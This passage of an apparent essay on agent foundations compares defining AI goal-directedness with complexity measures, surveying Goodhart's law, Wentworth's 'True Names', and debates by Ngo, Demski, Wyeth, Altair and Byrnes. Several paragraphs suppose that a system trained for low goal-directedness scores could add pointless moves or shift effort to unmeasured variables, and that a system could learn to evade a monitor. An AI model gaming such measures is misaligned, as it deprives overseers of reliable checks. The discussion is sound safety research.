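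A claim that a system is goal-directed is also easier to test if it names the goal. Shalizi complained that complexity measures are almost never related to any other variable, so it is hard to know what would show that a measure is wrong. If somebody says that the goal of a drone with a faulty map is to deliver pizzas, we can correct the map and see where the drone lands. So the field might learn to identify goals reliably without ever agreeing on how to measure their strength, or agree on a measure of strength without learning to identify goals reliably.

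Researchers can also do things to AI systems that they can't do to bacteria. They can copy a system, run it in thousands of slightly different worlds, retrain it and record everything that happens inside it. Above all, they can write a program that explicitly searches for ways to reach a chosen goal, then test whether they can identify that goal using a given definition. This would provide the kind of independent check that made PCI convincing, which was people's own reports of whether they had been conscious. A trained network is less useful here because it may not pursue the reward it was trained on, as in the mazes with green exits. A definition that works on hand-written programs could still fail on trained networks.

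The difference that worries me most is that a definition used for safety has to withstand optimisation. Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to stop being a good one once somebody optimises for it. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny useless ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made a few huge ones.

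Complexity measures have rarely faced this kind of pressure, because the things they measure, such as genomes, don't benefit from appearing simple. Cyclomatic complexity is an exception, and programmers can easily get around it. A routine with 15 decisions scores 16, which is too high for a team that rejects anything above 10. Splitting it into two routines, with eight and seven decisions, gives scores of nine and eight, but the program still makes the same decisions.

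Something similar could happen if developers trained AI systems to have low goal-directedness scores. In Cliff World, making one move in ten at random reduced the maximum entropy score for the true goal to 2.4. A system trained to score low might therefore learn to add a few pointless moves while still heading for its goal most of the time. It might also shift its efforts to variables that nobody is measuring. Neither weakness matters much when a scientist studies a system that wasn't trained against the measure.

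Some definitions in the complexity literature do hold up against an adversary. The definitions of a secure pseudorandom generator and of Martin-Löf randomness cover every attack of a certain kind instead of listing known attacks. A definition of goal-directedness meant for safety may need the same form. For example, it could require a low score under every choice of variables that an inspector could reasonably make. I haven't seen anyone work this out.

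### Whether alignment needs an exact definition

Wentworth thinks alignment does need definitions this strong, and calls them "True Names". A True Name is a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended however hard somebody optimises against it. The example in *Why Agent Foundations?* is a device that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers could require zero correlation between the internal signal and the radio signal, but a clever adversary might still learn something from more complicated statistics.

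Suppose, for example, that the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio emits its square. The correlation is zero, because the cases with −1 and 1 cancel out. But anyone who hears a 0 knows that the internal signal was 0, and on average the radio output reveals 0.918 bits about the signal. If the designers require zero mutual information instead, the internal signal has the same probabilities whatever the radio emits, so an eavesdropper can learn nothing about it from the radio alone. This guarantee covers only the channels the designers include, and a device can also leak secrets through its power consumption.

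Wentworth argues that we need True Names because training will optimise an AI system very hard for whatever people can measure. Human approval is an imperfect proxy for what is good, and the goal a system learns may be an imperfect proxy for the one its developers trained it on. With a True Name for goals, people could inspect the trained system for a goal nobody intended. Wentworth admits that people have sometimes managed without a True Name. Markets and reputations produced good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times before getting them right, and they might not get many attempts with powerful AI.

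Wentworth proposes testing a candidate True Name by showing, through proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties we expect of the concept. This is close to the requirement that a precise core support the theorems people wanted. Mutual information, which belongs to the same family of ideas as entropy, passes the test. So the complexity record contains at least one example of what Wentworth is looking for, although mutual information is a True Name for shared information and nobody thinks it is one for complexity.

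Richard Ngo argued in 2018 that such a definition is unlikely for intelligence. He compared momentum, which has a precise equation, with evolutionary fitness, which is just as important in its own field but which nobody can capture in a simple formula, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. He thought reasoning and intelligence are more like fitness, since the examples we have, in animals and neural networks, are so messy. He was explaining this view more than proving it, and later said the main disagreement was about how much we can learn about the systems we actually worry about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence.

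Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, accepted most of the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. Fitness is an inexact concept, yet biologists built the theory of evolution on it, including the theory of why animals help their relatives. If agency is like fitness, there may be a theory of comparable value to be found. Another researcher objected that people can build much more on exact concepts. Engineers built many layers between logic gates and search engines, and could rely on each layer without thinking about the ones below. An inexact concept supports only conclusions close to it, such as that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. The researcher doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be exact enough to support many layers.

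Complexity research supports both sides to some extent. Shannon's entropy became the basis for much engineering, including the compression methods in every phone. Effective complexity has remained closer to fitness, a helpful concept for which different people get different numbers. But inexact concepts may be enough for some safety work. A monitor that flags suspicious plans can be useful even if nobody can define a plan, as long as the monitored system isn't learning to evade it.

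Cole Wyeth's comparison of agency to life, in *We are confused about agency*, is closer to Ngo's view. Wyeth thinks expected utility theory works well for ideal agents with unlimited computing power, but doesn't expect a clean theory for agents with limits. A commenter replied that a theory of limited agents should turn into the ideal theory as the limits disappear. Wyeth answered that a clean theory would have this property, but that this doesn't show one exists. I think Wyeth is right about the logic.

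Another commenter accepted the comparison with life but drew the opposite conclusion, because biologists before Darwin also had a large literature and still lacked the most important idea. Wyeth suspects the study of agency is already more formal and unified than biology was in 1800. Wyeth advises working on narrower confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. This would be sensible even if a general theory turned up later.

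Alex Altair takes computability as the model instead. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair writes that Alan Turing didn't need experiments to work out what computation is, and that agency researchers likewise have enough experience of agents already but don't yet understand the information they have. One reader replied that computation may be unusual in how neatly it can be formalised, and that people remember the few mathematical ideas that turned out to describe the world and forget the rest. The reader added that humans and current AI systems are available for testing, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents that doesn't apply to either.

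The warning about selection is fair, but it also applies to the philosophers who expect most scientific concepts to fragment, since they drew on a list of concepts that had fragmented. On experiments, I think the critic has the better case. Turing could study computation by reasoning because people already agreed on what following a procedure looks like. People agree much less about which AI systems have goals.

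Fernand0, in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of posts from June 2026, argues that only two positions are sensible. Either a theory of agency will be a self-contained network of concepts and proofs, like computability theory, or the task is ill-posed. An ill-posed task might be meaningless, depend on some larger theory, or mix up several unrelated tasks, like an attempt around 1800 to find one explanation for the blueness of the sky and of lapis lazuli. On this view, calls for more "empirical grounding" make no sense, because building computers doesn't improve the theory of computability, and if there is no theory of agency, experiments can't ground it.

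One commenter objected that a theory can be valid without experiments but must describe existing AI systems to help align them. Fernand0 agreed that a theory describing existing systems would be the best outcome, but thought that understanding some simpler and more powerful kind of agent might also protect us from more complicated ones. Another commenter asked what "empirical grounding" meant.

The history of causal states suggests that the choice isn't so stark. The uniqueness theorem is pure mathematics, but experiments gave the theory a use in AI by showing that transformers represent an observer's beliefs. Fernand0 accepts that experiments can help people decide which parts of a theory to pursue, but counts that work as outside the theory. So the disagreement is partly about where one field ends and another begins.

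Alignment researchers often want AI systems that increase people's agency, accept correction and don't manipulate anyone. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that these ideas seem simple only because we picture people as having a free will with no causes behind it. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the action back to Bob's will instead of yours. But everyone's desires have earlier causes, including hormones, upbringing and conversations with other people, which makes it very hard to distinguish manipulation from good advice.

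Byrnes finds problems with each of several proposed definitions. One compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but telling someone a true fact can change what they want. Another counts something as an agent when its results are easier to predict than its actions, but a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips who then makes a clever plan to get them still passes that test. A third, based on Flint's idea of optimization, requires the AI not to steer what people end up wanting. Byrnes replies that an AI can't explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and that people's beliefs affect their desires. Byrnes's current guess is that none of these concepts has a True Name, or at least not one that helps with alignment.

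This argument is strong for manipulation but weaker for goal-directedness in machines. Byrnes considers whether agency is like temperature, which physicists define precisely even though it, too, is a concept for observers who can't track every particle. The only objection to this idea is that it wouldn't separate advice from manipulation, and we don't need that distinction to tell whether a trained network is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.
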